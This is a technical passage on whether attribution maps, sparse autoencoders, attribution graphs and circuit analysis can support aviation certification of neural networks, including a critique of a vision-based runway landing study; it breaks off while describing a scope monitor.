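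Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 explanation methods on eight image networks under identical conditions. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers, and some methods that did well on the former did very poorly on the latter. GradCAM and its relatives scored highest on a test of whether the map's peak fell inside a box around the object. A stricter test, using the object's exact outline, showed that their lead came mostly from the first test being too easy to separate the methods. A common faithfulness measure hardly distinguished the methods. The methods EASA lists were chosen with convolutional networks in mind, so an applicant with a transformer can't assume they work.

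Explaining a failure is harder than explaining a success. *PhaseWin* (2026) looked for the image regions that should have led a vision model to the correct label when it had chosen a wrong one. Every method scored lower on this task than on explaining the label the model did choose. On one large model, a direct search over sets of regions scored more than twice as high as RISE, an older method based on random masks. This progress matters for missed pedestrians, where engineers most need an explanation.

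Even a good score on a hiding test may mislead. Blanking part of an image can make the network reach its answer by a different internal route, which *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) calls pathway rerouting. The output then behaves as the map predicted, but the test has measured a computation that the network never performed on the original image. Scoring the network's internal features doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that SHAP scores for these features correlated only weakly, at about 0.26, with the size of their actual effects and did not reliably indicate the direction.

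*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. One checks whether the attribution scores add up to the change in output, a test that integrated gradients pass by construction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a definition that a certification engineer could use more easily. Scores are faithful if they predict the effects of a stated set of input changes within a stated tolerance, and if the network met such changes in training. By this definition, gradients fail because they describe smaller changes than the ones people ask about, and methods that blank out inputs fail because the network never saw blanked inputs.

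### When the applicant chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where the person providing the explanation benefits if it looks good. A bank explaining a decision to a loan applicant is an example of the second. Certification falls between the two. A manufacturer wants a safe aircraft as much as the authority does, but it also wants approval for a network it has usually spent years on by the time it submits explanations.

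The provider chooses the explanation method and its parameters, the reference data, and which of several equally accurate models to use, and each choice can change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues describe two models that agreed on 94% of predictions for a diabetes dataset but received different SHAP explanations for the same patient. In another example, changing only the reference dataset moved nearly all the credit from one input to another.

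Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately make a model's explanations look acceptable when its behavior is not. Authorities should know this is possible, but honest selection among methods may be the more common problem. A team that tries five methods, gets noisy maps from four, and submits the fifth because it neatly outlines the runway has broken no rule, and EXP-03 doesn't require it to report the other four.

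An authority that inspected everything, including the source code and training data, could detect a badly implemented explanation method. But Bordt and colleagues argue that it couldn't determine which of two properly implemented explanations is correct, because no single correct one exists. They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly. This argument is strong for any question the examiner can think of, but weaker for unintended functions that nobody has suspected, where an explanation might suggest what to test.

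### Three ways to keep them useful

Explanations work best as debugging aids. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts how molecules behave, and noticed that atoms with different neighbours were getting identical scores. They then found that the network's architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about their bonds. The scores only had to raise a suspicion, which they confirmed by other means. Similarly, if a map highlighted a painted marking, engineers could test the marking on its own. A map that doesn't highlight the marking is much weaker evidence, because every failure described above can produce one.

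A different reply is to use methods with stated guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient does answer questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger ones they propose querying the network many times. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input. To find out whether changing one input by up to δ can shift the output by more than ε, try n random changes. The test never raises a false alarm, and it catches a real effect with probability

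1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten pixels. The guarantee also depends on L. If an engineer can only show that L is below 100, the single-input test needs about 640 queries for the same 92%, and the ten-pixel test becomes impossible in practice. The applicant gets a sound robustness test near one image, which resembles the measurements of sensitivity to small input changes that the FAA wants but does not explain the cause.

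The authority could also name the method, baseline, reference data and tolerance before the applicant trained the final network, so that no one could choose the most flattering map. The results of Nishankar and colleagues make this difficult, because a method that suits one architecture may fail on another or not apply to it at all. Applicants could also train the network to suit a known method, as the work on agreement suggests. An authority could reduce that risk by specifying the changes and the tolerance but withholding its own test images, much as automotive developers use images from an independent team.

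### Against the four jobs

Attribution adds little to testing as evidence that a network implements every requirement. It does help with Salay and Czarnecki's question of whether a network passed for the right reason, because a map centred on a pedestrian suggests that the detector responded to the right part of that image.

Explanations of single outputs can help engineers find behaviour that no requirement may justify. Even perfectly faithful explanations can't meet EASA's goal of showing the absence of unintended behaviours, because they cover only the images that engineers choose to explain.

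A reviewer who wants to read the design gets a list of inputs with scores. The list leaves out the logic, as the `and` and `or` versions of the gear warning show. If the method is implementation-invariant, the list also doesn't connect the scores to the weights.

Comparing a network's answers before and after a change finds errors directly, and with less work than comparing its maps. If engineers retrained the sign classifier for hail, they could compare old and new maps for the same images of rain and look closely at those that differ. But two equally accurate networks can produce different maps while giving the same answers, so many of the differences would be false alarms. The network could also get a sign wrong while its map hardly changed.

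## Features and circuits as the missing design layer

Scores such as SHAP depend only on a network's inputs and outputs, so they can't replace the low-level requirements that a trained network lacks. Mechanistic interpretability works on the weights and activations instead. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, cite a comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled program. An engineer without the source code can work out from the machine instructions which memory locations hold which quantities and which instructions belong together. Researchers hope to recover similar structure from a network's weights.

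The strongest case for using interpretability in certification starts from Aravantinos and Diehl's point that nobody has managed to break functions like obstacle recognition into low-level requirements. But a network that recognises obstacles must contain some breakdown of the problem. If researchers could find the pieces, engineers could write the low-level requirements after training. Features would be the quantities in those requirements, like `alt_ft` in LLR-118, and circuits would be the code. A reviewer could then trace a requirement to a circuit and its weights, and back again. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that audits and certification need methods of this kind, which generate verifiable causal evidence about a model's behaviour.

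Under DO-178C, engineers who found a circuit that served no requirement could remove it, or write a derived requirement for it and pass that to the safety assessment. But a requirement recovered from a network only describes the network, so someone still has to compare it with the high-level requirement and decide whether the design is acceptable.

### What the record would contain

The record for the single unit that computes the gear warning would fit on one line. It would link LLR-118 to the numbers 0.83, 1.27 and −1.6, give their function as `and`, and list the four possible inputs as the check. A record for a runway detector would need more entries, like the invented ones below.

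| Entry | Example | Counterpart in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | Report a runway when one is visible within 3 km. | HLR-31 |
| Recovered low-level requirement | Report a runway when two long edges converge and a row of stripes lies between them. | LLR-118 |
| Features | "Long edge" and "row of stripes", each as a pattern of activations in a named layer | Variables such as `alt_ft` |
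| Circuit | The connections between these features, and the weights that implement them | The assignment to `gear_warning` |
| Causal evidence | How far confidence falls when engineers remove the stripe feature | The tests of LLR-118 |
| Scope | The images on which the description held | The altitudes and gear positions that LLR-118 covers |
| Remainder | The part of the network's computation that no entry explains | Lines that no test ran |

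Most published work concerns the middle rows. Job 2, showing that nothing is present that no requirement justifies, depends on the last one.

### Finding features

The obvious place to look for a design is the single unit, or neuron. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka therefore define a feature as a direction in activation space. If x is the list of activations in one layer, the linear representation hypothesis holds that x is approximately a sum:

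x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction that stands for one concept, fᵢ is how strongly the concept is present in the current input, and b is a constant.

A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons, provided that few of them are present at once, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120° apart. If only concept 1 is present, the neurons' values are x = (1, 0). Multiplying x by a concept's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives a reading for that concept. The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative values with zero leaves only concept 1. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identify the right pair, but at half strength. Studying one neuron at a time would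 not reveal these concepts, because each neuron responds to at least two of them.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from recorded activations. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns x into feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximation of x:

f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

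The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero for any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of W_d are the candidate directions, which usually far outnumber the neurons. Researchers name a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

A sparse autoencoder's training loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, but it doesn't measure whether the network uses a feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An applicant who reported only the 71% would badly mislead a reviewer about how many features the autoencoder had found.

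Sparse autoencoders have also been disappointing on practical tasks. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. They did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use labelled examples to find one direction in a model's activations. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders could help identify misleading correlations in data, but that simple methods achieved similar results. The researchers did not rule out uses on other tasks.

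A probe could check whether a runway detector represents threshold stripes, but only if engineers know to look for them. Autoencoders were attractive because they need no labels and might reveal a concept nobody had thought of, such as the stripes. Their worse performance than probes doesn't refute that hope, because the comparison used a known target. The recovery rate of 7–9% is more direct evidence against it.

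### From features to an attribution graph

Even an accurate list of features would be only part of a design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that features describe a layer's activations in isolation, whereas behaviour comes from components interacting across layers. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, presents the most developed method for describing those interactions. They studied language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In these models, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and layers of ordinary neurons process it at each position.

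The method replaces the ordinary layers with a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations, but a transcoder takes a layer's input and learns to reproduce its output, so it can do the layer's work. Anthropic's version is cross-layer, meaning that each feature can contribute to the output of every later layer too. To explain one output, the researchers go through these steps:

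1. Run the original model on a prompt and record which transcoder features are active.
2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's output, so that the totals match exactly. Nobody can interpret the contents of an error node.
3. Fix the attention patterns at their values for this prompt. Direct effects between features are then linear, so feature s contributes its activation times a weight, aₛ × w, to feature t.
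4. Draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows. This is the attribution graph.
5. Remove the points and arrows with little influence on the output, then group related features by hand.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check that it responds as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied attribution graphs to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas features to Texas features and on to features that promote "Austin", alongside a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a saliency map offers, because the researchers changed an intermediate step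 and got the answer that the graph implied.

The same work shows that the method is far from providing a complete record. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features. When it replaced the ordinary layers, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. The test used prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. Each graph adds up only because error nodes account for the part the transcoder does not explain. Removing minor nodes cuts a graph to about a tenth of its size and typically loses another 20% of the explained behaviour. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

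Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the figure is useful as a candid report on their own method but could not serve as a measurement in a certification file.

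An attribution graph also has a narrower scope than a low-level requirement, because it describes one prompt. Connections that hold across prompts were harder for Ameisen and colleagues to understand, although they had some success with addition of small numbers. Their method holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one place and not another. When they asked the model a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was the right option. A graph of a runway detector built as a vision transformer would have the same gap. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) widens the scope somewhat by proving that some attention mechanisms persist for every input within a stated distance of the one studied, but it leaves whole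 circuits to future work.

### Testing a circuit by changing the network

Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, its average value, or its value on an unrelated input. In patching, they copy an activation from one run into another, as in the swap of California for Texas. If the component matters in the way they claim, the output should change accordingly.

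Three measures summarise such tests. Call the whole network M and the proposed circuit C. When researchers evaluate C, they ablate everything outside it.

- Faithfulness: C performs the task about as well as M. This is a narrower test than faithfulness in general, which asks whether an explanation matches the real computation.
- Completeness: C and M still perform alike after researchers ablate the same parts of C in both. This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.
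- Minimality: C contains no spare parts. For each part, there is some set of other parts whose removal makes that part matter.

Suppose the runway detector's confidence is max(e, m), where e is evidence from the runway's edges and m is evidence from a painted marking. On images that show both, e and m are 1. A circuit that contains only e is faithful, because it also gives 1. But it is not complete, because when researchers ablate e, the network still gives 1 and the circuit gives 0. Adding m makes the circuit complete, and m passes the minimality test because it matters once e is gone. But if none of the test images contained the marking, m would always be 0, and the circuit with only e would pass all three tests.

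The results also depend on how researchers ablate neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs. Setting a neuron to zero can put a network in a state it never reaches in normal use, so its response may reveal little about how it normally operates.

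Tests on attribution graphs have had mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence scores in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good enough to suggest where to look. In a broader comparison of the replacement model with the original, the effects of a change matched reasonably well one layer later, but the discrepancies grew with each further layer. The predictions are therefore weakest when an engineer wants to trace a change in an early layer of a runway detector all the way to its output.

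*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit. The checklist includes evidence that the circuit is sufficient, necessary and sparse, results on held-out data, comparisons with random baselines, and stability across random seeds. An authority could adapt this list more easily than EASA's EXP-03, which has no criteria for rejecting an explanation.

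### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass such tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. One network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They found 85 different circuits in it that reproduced its behaviour without error. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates, giving 45,543 explanations in all. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched them, they found perfect matches for both.

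As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation.

In conventional software, programmers can implement a requirement in many ways, but the aircraft runs only one of them, and the comment `[LLR-118]` points to the assignment that runs. A network's weights are also fixed, but they support several incompatible accounts of what the network does. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter if an explanation only has to predict behaviour or help someone control it. It matters for a certification decision when the detector relies on edges according to one account and on the marking according to another, and both accounts reproduce every test result. Engineers could tell the two apart by testing the detector on an image of the marking alone, but only if they had thought of both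 accounts.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that circuits with different components were functionally interchangeable. If that holds, an authority could accept any of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, reached the opposite conclusion from one small model, GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, such as the ablation method and the measure of success, using only settings from published work.

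The result was 7,561 analyses that each produced a circuit. Mahale used fixed rules to convert each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of analyses, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, attributed it to late layers. Using the same measure of success for every analysis reduced the disagreement only to 59%. When Mahale compared only the layers identified by circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The circuits were more consistent than random ones of equal size, so they did carry information. But the examples that different circuits got right overlapped hardly more than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the circuits being interchangeable.

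*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the inputs and kept the task the same, while Mahale changed the analysis. Mahale's figure comes from one model and one task, and it depends on the choice of statements. His proposed remedy would work regardless of the exact figure. An applicant would declare every defensible way of doing the analysis, run them all, and report what share supports the filed claim. This would also address the problem of teams trying five methods and submitting the most favorable result.

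#### What changes when engineers retrain

Salay and colleagues objected in 2017 that a slightly different training set could change a network's internal structure arbitrarily, and there is now evidence for a related effect. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of neurons that carried the answer contained two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Language models that differed only in their random seed also differed in how many attention heads (the components of an attention layer) they needed. In one language model, that number went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training.

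For job 4, locating the effect of a change, this means an old record might not apply after retraining, even if every test result stayed the same. Engineers who retrained the sign classifier to handle hail would have to find the circuits again before comparing them with the old ones. The comparison might at least show that the new network had begun to rely on something else.

He and colleagues also give a way to calculate how many interventions a claim about a circuit needs. Let α be the acceptable chance of certifying a false claim and D* the information per trial that separates the network from the nearest one for which the claim is false. Any certificate that is sure to succeed on a true claim needs at least

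log(1/α) / D*

trials on average. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is about 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. This happens when two networks give the same outputs by different mechanisms and the experimenter can only see the outputs. For claims that a small set of components is enough, D* shrinks with the square of the margin by which the best set clears the threshold. A margin one tenth as large therefore needs about 100 times as many trials.

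In tests on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the approach certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. This is the best evidence so far that engineers could attach a stated error rate to a link between a behaviour and a part of a network. However, a typical claim is that some set of at most k heads is enough to carry an answer, and finding one such set establishes it. Job 2 also requires a claim about everything outside the set.

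### The unexplained remainder

Most circuit research starts from a chosen behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the components responsible. This can support job 1, because the behaviour might be one that a requirement specifies. No search starts from an unintended function, because nobody has chosen that behaviour to study.

Structural coverage avoids this problem because it starts from the code and makes engineers account for every part the tests missed. A similar procedure for networks would go through every weight. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for a sample of weights in four small language models. They set each weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They counted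 a weight as interpretable only if, on new text, it mattered where the rule applied and hardly mattered elsewhere.

In Pythia-70m, an ordinary pretrained model, 12% of the sampled weights passed on the text used to derive the rules, but only 0.4% passed reliably on new text. In a model trained so that about 99% of its weights were zero, 15% of the remaining weights passed reliably. These figures overstate how many weights would be traceable enough for certification, because a rule for when a weight matters doesn't fully state its purpose.

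The percentage explained also depends heavily on what one counts. Counting the zero weights as explained, because they do nothing, raises the 15% to 99.15%. Other studies differ in what they count.

| What the figure counts | Share accounted for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Next tokens that stayed the same with the transcoder in place | 50% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Prompts on which graphs gave satisfying insight | About 25% | Lindsey and colleagues |
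| Variation in artificial activations | About 71% | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* |
| True features behind the same activations | 7–9% for three of four designs | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* |
| Nonzero weights with a reliable rule | 0.4% to 15% | Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim |

Nobody can convert one of these figures into another, and none of them has a value at which job 2 would be done.

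The remainder is also a likely place for an unintended function. Suppose a painted marking appears in one training image in 10,000, and missing it adds 1 to the squared error for that image. Leaving it out raises the autoencoder's average error by only 0.0001. With a limited number of features, training will favour more common concepts, so an autoencoder could have a very low average error and still have no feature for the marking. Ameisen and colleagues' method failed on unusual input when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes in the graph for the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace why the model refused.

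*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, identifies the same gap from the regulator's side. It sets eight requirements for auditing a model's internals. Under these requirements, domain experts define the safety properties, auditors locate and validate the relevant circuits, and someone translates the explanations into the experts' terms with an estimate of coverage. After a correction, auditors check that it lasts and has no side effects. According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements.

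One obstacle is locating circuits automatically at scale. Tools are improving, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), an open library for building and testing feature circuits, has been run on models with up to 14 billion parameters. But someone still has to choose the prompts and interpret the graphs, and a certification record would need circuits for every behaviour in the ODD.

The other is translating circuits faithfully into the concepts of the field and measuring how much the translation covers. Ameisen and colleagues had trouble with this even in arithmetic, where they could check every case. From example texts, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They also looked for a feature that was active whenever Claude 3.5 Haiku was about to write "during", but none was active on all twelve of their prompts. A runway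 detector might likewise have dozens of features for threshold stripes at particular angles and distances, and an engineer who labelled them all "stripes" would hide any conditions under which none of them responds.

### Whether small networks are easier

An applicant could reply that most of this evidence comes from language models, which perform thousands of tasks, whereas a certified network usually does one thing. The helicopter weight estimator has 350 inputs and one output. Its developers control the training, can keep the network small, and know its operational design domain. Researchers have begun to test features on a vision-based landing system. When a network is small enough, they can sometimes use its mechanisms to build proofs about it.

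The reply is partly right. Méloux and colleagues found far fewer explanations in narrower networks, and the transcoder's main weakness, missing features, should be less severe when there are fewer concepts to represent. But they also found that networks trained on two to four logic functions at once had fewer valid explanations than networks trained on one. A network trained to do less has spare capacity, which allows more explanations of how it works. Even a small network can have many explanations, since the one with 85 perfect circuits had only six hidden neurons.

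A developer's control over training may matter more than model size. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, and found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. The model could still do a task when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit.

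Gao and colleagues mapped a complete circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, that determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened the string, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. A reviewer could compare this circuit with a requirement almost as easily as they could compare code with one.

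Another circuit determines whether the model closes a nested list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model made those mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is the most encouraging result for job 3, because the researchers found the weakness by reading a network, much as a reviewer would have found it by reading code that computes an average.

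The same work gives a sense of how much effort job 2 would take. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A search for unintended function would have to account for the other 32, whether or not they serve a purpose. Gao and colleagues took about a researcher-day to work out each of the three circuits they studied closely. They also say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. A runway detector may not need to be larger than that, but it has to run on an avionics processor, and these results come from text, not images.

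*Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for finding provably stable circuits in image classifiers. It leaves out components whose membership in the circuit is unstable. The resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer components and were up to 56% more accurate than those from earlier methods. In the paper's example, the circuit for "African crocodile" keeps neurons that respond to teeth and drops ones that respond to a bird. The result is a better description of a crocodile but possibly a worse one of the network, because the classifier may sometimes rely on the bird. If it does, the reviewer needs to know, and the certified circuit would not show it.

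The manufacturer could avoid this by installing the circuit in place of the full network. The bird neurons would then be absent from the aircraft as well as from the description, and engineers would measure the circuit's own accuracy over the whole ODD. Losing everything outside the circuit might be acceptable for a network with a single task. The remainder would shrink to the weights inside the circuit that the engineers could not explain, which they could count.

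## A test on a vision-based landing system

Most of the circuits that researchers have mapped come from language models and photograph classifiers. In May 2026, four researchers at Stanford University applied related methods to a network that finds the corners of a runway in a camera image. They argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) that the results could help an applicant satisfy EASA.

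They accept that a full account of such a network's mechanism is out of reach, so they look for conditions that any acceptable network should meet. The network should represent the structure that matters for the task, such as runway edges and threshold stripes, separately from incidental appearance, such as haze, lighting and colour. They call the first content and the second style, and the network's output should depend mostly on content. A network that fails these conditions would be hard to defend, though meeting them would not guarantee that it is safe.

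### From an image to four corners

The landing system estimates the camera's position by comparing where the runway's corners appear in the image with the runway's known dimensions. Small errors matter because a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide. Suppose a runway 3 km away is 10 pixels wide, and the system estimates distance from width alone. If it measured 12 pixels, it would place the aircraft 2.5 km away. Valentin and colleagues say that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

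The network is a vision transformer, DINOv2-S, which its developers had already trained on a large collection of general images. It divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches and turns each patch p into an embedding zₚ, a list of 384 numbers. A small final stage, the head, has one set of weights w for each corner and computes:

scoreₚ = w · zₚ

shareₚ = e^scoreₚ / (sum of e^score over all patches)

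corner = sum of shareₚ × centreₚ

The corner estimate is therefore an average of the patches' centres, weighted towards the patches with the highest scores. The head has only 1,536 weights, too few to do much computation, so the embeddings must contain nearly everything the network has computed about the runway. The team chose a transformer partly because the embeddings of convolutional networks are harder to analyse. An applicant who wants this kind of evidence would have to choose a transformer too, before training.

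The training images come from LARDv2, a dataset of runway approaches drawn from the X-Plane flight simulator, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. Valentin and colleagues simplified the task. They assumed a separate system would find the runway first, so they cropped every image at random until the crop contained the whole runway. Where an airport has parallel runways, they painted a small coloured square in the corner of the image to tell the network which one to use. They trained five copies of the pretrained network and five networks of the same design from random weights.

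| Average over five training runs | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Median error on test images | 1.91 pixels | 3.19 pixels |
| Mean error on test images | 4.39 pixels | 7.45 pixels |
| Share of the head's reliance on content | 81.7% | 79.8% |

The median error is just under two pixels, so nearly half of the test images could have errors larger than two pixels. Valentin and colleagues attribute the much higher mean to images in which the runway is largely hidden or partly out of frame.

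### Sorting 512 atoms into content and style

The team used K-SVD, an older alternative to the sparse autoencoder, to find features in the embeddings. K-SVD approximates each embedding as a sum of at most eight directions, which the team calls atoms, from a dictionary of 512. The dictionary reproduced over 90% of the variance in a held-out batch of embeddings.

That figure covers only the embeddings used to fit the dictionary, which for each image were the four patches with the most weight in the head and one summary embedding. The paper gives no reconstruction figure for the other 250 or so patches, which are mostly background, although the team later uses the dictionary on every patch. Valentin and colleagues also do not report the corner errors that result when the head uses reconstructed embeddings, which would be a more direct test than variance. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) run this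 kind of test on a language model in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replacing its activations with their reconstructions and measuring how much the predictions worsen. The missing 10% could matter, because a patch is 14 pixels wide and the estimate has to be much finer than that. If two neighbouring patches share the weight equally, a change to 64% and 36% moves the corner by two pixels.

The team then labels each atom by how evenly it is active across the four image sources. For each source, they compute the share of patches on which the atom is active, and then take

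CV = standard deviation of the four shares / their mean

An atom active on 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of the patches from four sources has a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.14. An atom active on 18%, 1%, 1% and 0% has the same mean but a CV of about 1.5. The first probably responds to something that all runway approaches share, and the second to the appearance of one source.

Valentin and colleagues call an atom content if its CV is below the median and style if it is above, so half of the atoms are always content. Even a network that had learned only the look of each source would have 256 content atoms. The split is therefore not evidence that a network separates content from style.

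The label also measures stability across sources, which is only a stand-in for relevance. Three of the four sources use satellite imagery, and a painted marking beside a runway could appear in all three, so its atom might be stable enough to count as content. Valentin and colleagues raise the same problem with clear skies, which would look like content if all four sources had them. None of the images comes from a camera on an aircraft, so they may not include effects such as lens flare, raindrops or a dirty lens, which then could not be labelled as style.

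The team checked the labels by looking at the patches on which selected atoms were most active. The patches showed features such as threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines for four content atoms, and rendering artefacts and textures for four style atoms. This is encouraging, but it covers eight of 512 atoms, from what the team calls a "slightly curated" set. Coherent example images also may not establish that a feature affects the output, according to earlier work cited in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an aircraft image classifier. Valentin and colleagues leave the interventions that could establish this to future work.

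### What the 82% measures

To estimate how much the head relies on an atom, the team multiplies two quantities:

reliance = (size of the head's response to the atom's direction) × (atom's average strength over all patches)

In the pretrained networks, content atoms make up 81.7% of the total score, give or take 5.4 points between training runs. The paper's abstract describes this as "almost all" of the head's weight, but style atoms account for nearly a fifth.

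The comparison with the networks trained from scratch is more damaging, because their typical errors are about 70% larger but their content share, 79.8%, is statistically indistinguishable from that of the other version. Valentin and colleagues suggest that both versions do well on the test images because they rely on content, but acknowledge that this can't explain the gap between them. An authority that set a minimum content share would have treated both versions alike.

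The 82% share may also be high for reasons unrelated to the head. An atom that is active on nearly every patch has a low CV almost automatically, and the reliance score is also higher for atoms that are often active. Content atoms could therefore receive well over half of the total regardless of what the head learned. The paper does not report a control that replaces the head's weights with random ones, which would show how much of the share depends on training. Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks in a similar way to test saliency maps.

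The formula can also give a high reliance score to an atom that has no effect on the corner estimate. An atom that is equally strong in every patch raises every patch's score by the same amount, which leaves the shares and the estimate unchanged. Rare atoms can score too low because the formula averages over all patches and images, just as an autoencoder's average error can understate the effect of rare concepts. If an atom for a painted marking is active in one patch of one image in 10,000, its strength there is divided by about 2.6 million, so its reliance score is close to zero even if it determined the corner estimate in that image.

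### A monitor for missing features

The team also built a monitor that runs alongside the network. It flags an image as "out of model scope" if the image's embeddings lack the content that the head normally uses, and the system should then discard the estimate. This could happen within the ODD, for example on a clear day when the network fails to pick out the runway's edges but still returns four plausible corners.

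The monitor combines the patch embeddings into one summary, using the head's own weighting, and finds the summary's active atoms. It then computes

probability in scope = σ(b + sum of βⱼ over the active atoms), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

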